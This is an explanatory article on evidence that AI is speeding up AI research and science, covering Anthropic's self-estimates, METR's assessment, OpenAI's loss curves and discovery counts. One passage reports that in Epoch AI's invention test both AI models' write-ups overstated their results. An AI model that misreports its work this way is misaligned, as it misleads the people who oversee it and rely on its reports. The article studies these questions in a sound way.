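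So the disagreement is largely about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If researchers could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 experiments with the compute now needed for one. But they would gain this only once. To ease the bottleneck further, machine researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict what will work in large ones.

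The evidence is mixed. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. In response to such concerns about computing power, Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the methods for doing this. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test in which a company would randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare their progress. No company had published such an experiment when Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and called for more data.

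### AI research could accelerate alone

The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow* capabilities, and contrast them with the *broad* capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that make the program run faster, but it can't try thousands of ways to run a hospital. Machine researchers might therefore become far better than people at coding, mathematics and optimising software, while slow or expensive data collection limited progress elsewhere.

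AI research could accelerate without AI's usefulness in other fields growing any faster. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If the first doubling adds 10 points to some measure of AI's usefulness to hospitals, the second adds 5, and the third adds 2.5, then usefulness to hospitals rises at a steady 10 points a year throughout.

There is already a gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey is only weak evidence that the gap will last, because firms take time to adopt new technology and AI agents were far less capable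 for most of the three years before the survey.

Progress in narrow skills could also spill over into other fields. A system built only to score well on AI research benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help in fields where data are scarce.

Better AI can also help fund further AI research, because an AI company can buy more chips if its revenue grows or investors expect it to, even while the wider economy grows at its usual rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. So AI progress could speed up even if software alone can't sustain an acceleration. But three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year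 to more than $2.5 trillion. No company could keep that up for long unless AI also became useful enough in the rest of the economy to pay for it.

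## Has AI already made research faster?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the day-to-day work at the companies that build them, but this doesn't necessarily mean that technology was advancing faster. A chemist who uses AI to write twice as many papers may not write better ones, and better papers may still not lead to better batteries. Most available measures count tasks, code or papers, and only a few track progress in the technology itself.

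### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company oversees its AI agents and divides up its computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the estimate:

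1. Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and drew up a list of about 15,000 research and development tasks.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow.
3. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude grader rated the tasks on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

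"Led", the second-highest level, means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy, but Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. A constant bias in Claude's favour couldn't explain a jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, but the scale could exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below the "led" level in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to it.

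The 26 per cent is also a share of tasks, not a gain in speed. The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of the speed-up it would allow. If the tasks Claude led had taken 26 per cent of staff time, needed none once Claude led them, and staff spent the freed time on the remaining tasks, research would go 1.5 times as fast with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, and 1.8 times as fast with a σ of 0.5. Claude's help with the other tasks would increase the speed-up, while supervision and waiting for experiments would reduce it.

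Counts of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could do. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding test.

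Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's own randomised trial in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks with or without AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The AI tools of early 2025 are now out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them.

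### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

A better approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the team's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

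Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

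METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If that is right, improvement in methods and data must have sped up more than overall progress did. Suppose growth in training compute accounted for half of the earlier progress and still contributes the same amount each year. For the overall rate of progress to double, the contribution from methods and data must have tripled.

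Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. It said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July.

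These numbers are higher than some specialists expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models the company had not released.

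Reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems in steps, could also explain the timing. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because the same technique took longer to reach it. Epoch AI likewise found that three of its four measures of AI capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived.

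METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But if reasoning models explain all of it, each company should have sped up only once, so a second acceleration at OpenAI would be evidence for some other cause, especially if it appeared in a measure that reinforcement learning doesn't affect.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI published such a measure in November. Before a language model learns by reinforcement, it goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that developers score the result by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging over the whole text. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

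Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports these scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code the company kept out of training. The loss figures in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability, using a geometric average.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
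|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The change is more striking because each doubling of computing power usually lowers loss by less than the one before.

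The measurement has some problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The test consists of code, so adding more code to the training data could also lower the loss without improving the model as much at other things.

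Even if the acceleration is real, automation may have had little to do with it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a new model, finished around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI could apply two years of improvements at once and train larger models on chips it already had. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the default explanation.

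The longer record fits this account. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the 0.76 model in 2026, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice the earlier slope in METR's graph but only about a quarter of the later one. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the decline should slow again soon, whereas AI-driven research could keep it going. Pachocki himself says a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he does not seem to think it has already happened.

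Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate better methods from larger training runs. Some small-scale evidence about methods comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) paired public model designs from different years with public training data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The balance may differ in large models, which can learn from messier data. But Greenblatt has pointed out that AI researchers could test many data improvements simply by trying them, so automation could plausibly help here.

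Loss also leaves out a large part of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that models as a whole are improving seven times as fast.

### Do the new data change the estimates of feedback?

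Anthropic followed with its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates of their training compute were usually too high.

This matters for the feedback loop in AI research because overestimating the computing power behind recent models means underestimating recent gains in efficiency. The threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues assumed in July may therefore be too low for 2026, and the papers that Chan and colleagues used in September cover even older progress.

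But faster gains in efficiency don't by themselves mean higher returns to research, because research effort has also grown faster now that AI does more of the work. Nor does METR's estimate show that the loop can sustain itself. In the example where progress in methods tripled, AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration, so AI alone would have made progress 2.6 times as fast. Over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, that means research effort rose by 6 per cent a point if the duplication parameter (λ) is 1, or 12 per cent if λ is 0.5. Both are below their threshold of 15 per cent. The new data therefore suggest that some of the inputs are out of date, but they don't reverse the conclusion.

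### Research without a human researcher

An AI that could replace AI researchers should be able to complete a research project by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are not a fair test of invention.

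This was a demanding standard, because Epoch AI chose a method that people had already shown to work. Most human teams starting from scratch might also have fallen short. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. One training method and two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but both tests suggest that the agents were better at running experiments than at turning them into good research.

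AI's judgement about what to try next in research may be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that looked at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

Real projects are still harder for AI than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines how long a task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This gap limits what we can conclude from METR's work at Anthropic, because the doubled pace there applies to well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important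 parts of model training without people, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

### Counting discoveries

Anyone can check public discoveries, but not the companies' internal data. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) looks for changes in the rate of discovery in computer security, mathematics and algorithms up to early August 2026.

| What they counted | Earlier rate | 2026 |
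|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Rating of the chess engine Stockfish | Up about 50 points a year since 2013 | No acceleration |

The clearest acceleration is in the discovery of security flaws, and AI found many of the new ones in OpenSSL. But the number of serious flaws grew more slowly than the total. One database recorded 45 per cent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited rose by only 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw.

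The number of mathematics papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of open problems drawn up in advance are a better measure, since nobody can add easy problems afterwards. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from five such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. Cunningham and Rush, writing that month, considered this weak evidence of acceleration. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. That proof and the autumn's other results greatly strengthen the case that mathematics is progressing faster.

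Algorithms are the most surprising case. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of the seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms that they examined. One is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which resembles part of the work at AI companies. AI had made five contributions by August, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

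This is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace at Anthropic unless public and private research differ in some way. Companies may spend far more on running AI, use better unreleased models, or keep their discoveries secret. Cunningham and Rush consider all these possibilities, and warn that AI agents collected their data, so some errors probably remain.

### Scientists outside AI

There is little randomised evidence about how AI affects working scientists, and the best-known study claiming to provide it turned out to be unreliable. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that a company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that they then discovered 44 per cent more materials. In May 2025 his university, MIT, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

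Other studies compare scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, used the wording of abstracts to detect when scientists began writing with AI. These scientists then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on two servers for biology and social science. Some may have started using AI because they already had more to write up. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published, although complex writing had previously been a sign of a better paper.

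Papers have changed less in content than in number. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per arXiv paper, and no fall in errors in theorems since 2022. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. Counting theorems doesn't measure their importance, but these results are not evidence that the extra papers contain better research.

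AI may help scientists' careers more than it helps their fields. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered a slightly narrower range of topics. Most of the papers that used AI relied on older forms of machine learning. The comparison can't show how much AI itself helped, because successful scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools.

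### The productivity figures

If AI had already made technology advance much faster throughout the economy, productivity should eventually grow faster too. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 2 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025. The later rate is about the same as the average since 1947. Much of the increase came before AI agents could do useful research, and output per hour also rises when firms invest in more equipment, such as data centres.

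Faster research would take time to appear in these figures anyway. Suppose AI suddenly doubled research effort in every field. With λ at 1, the roughly one percentage point of yearly growth that comes from new ideas would at first become two, but only if firms could use each idea immediately. A new drug, for example, needs years of trials. The clearest acceleration so far is also in AI, mathematics and computer security, which make up a small part of the economy.

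AI can also raise productivity by helping with ordinary work, but Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used it for only about 1.4 per cent of work tasks in mid-2026. Scaling their modest scenario to that level of use would give a cumulative gain in total factor productivity of about a quarter of one per cent, too little to detect in figures that often change by a full percentage point from year to year.
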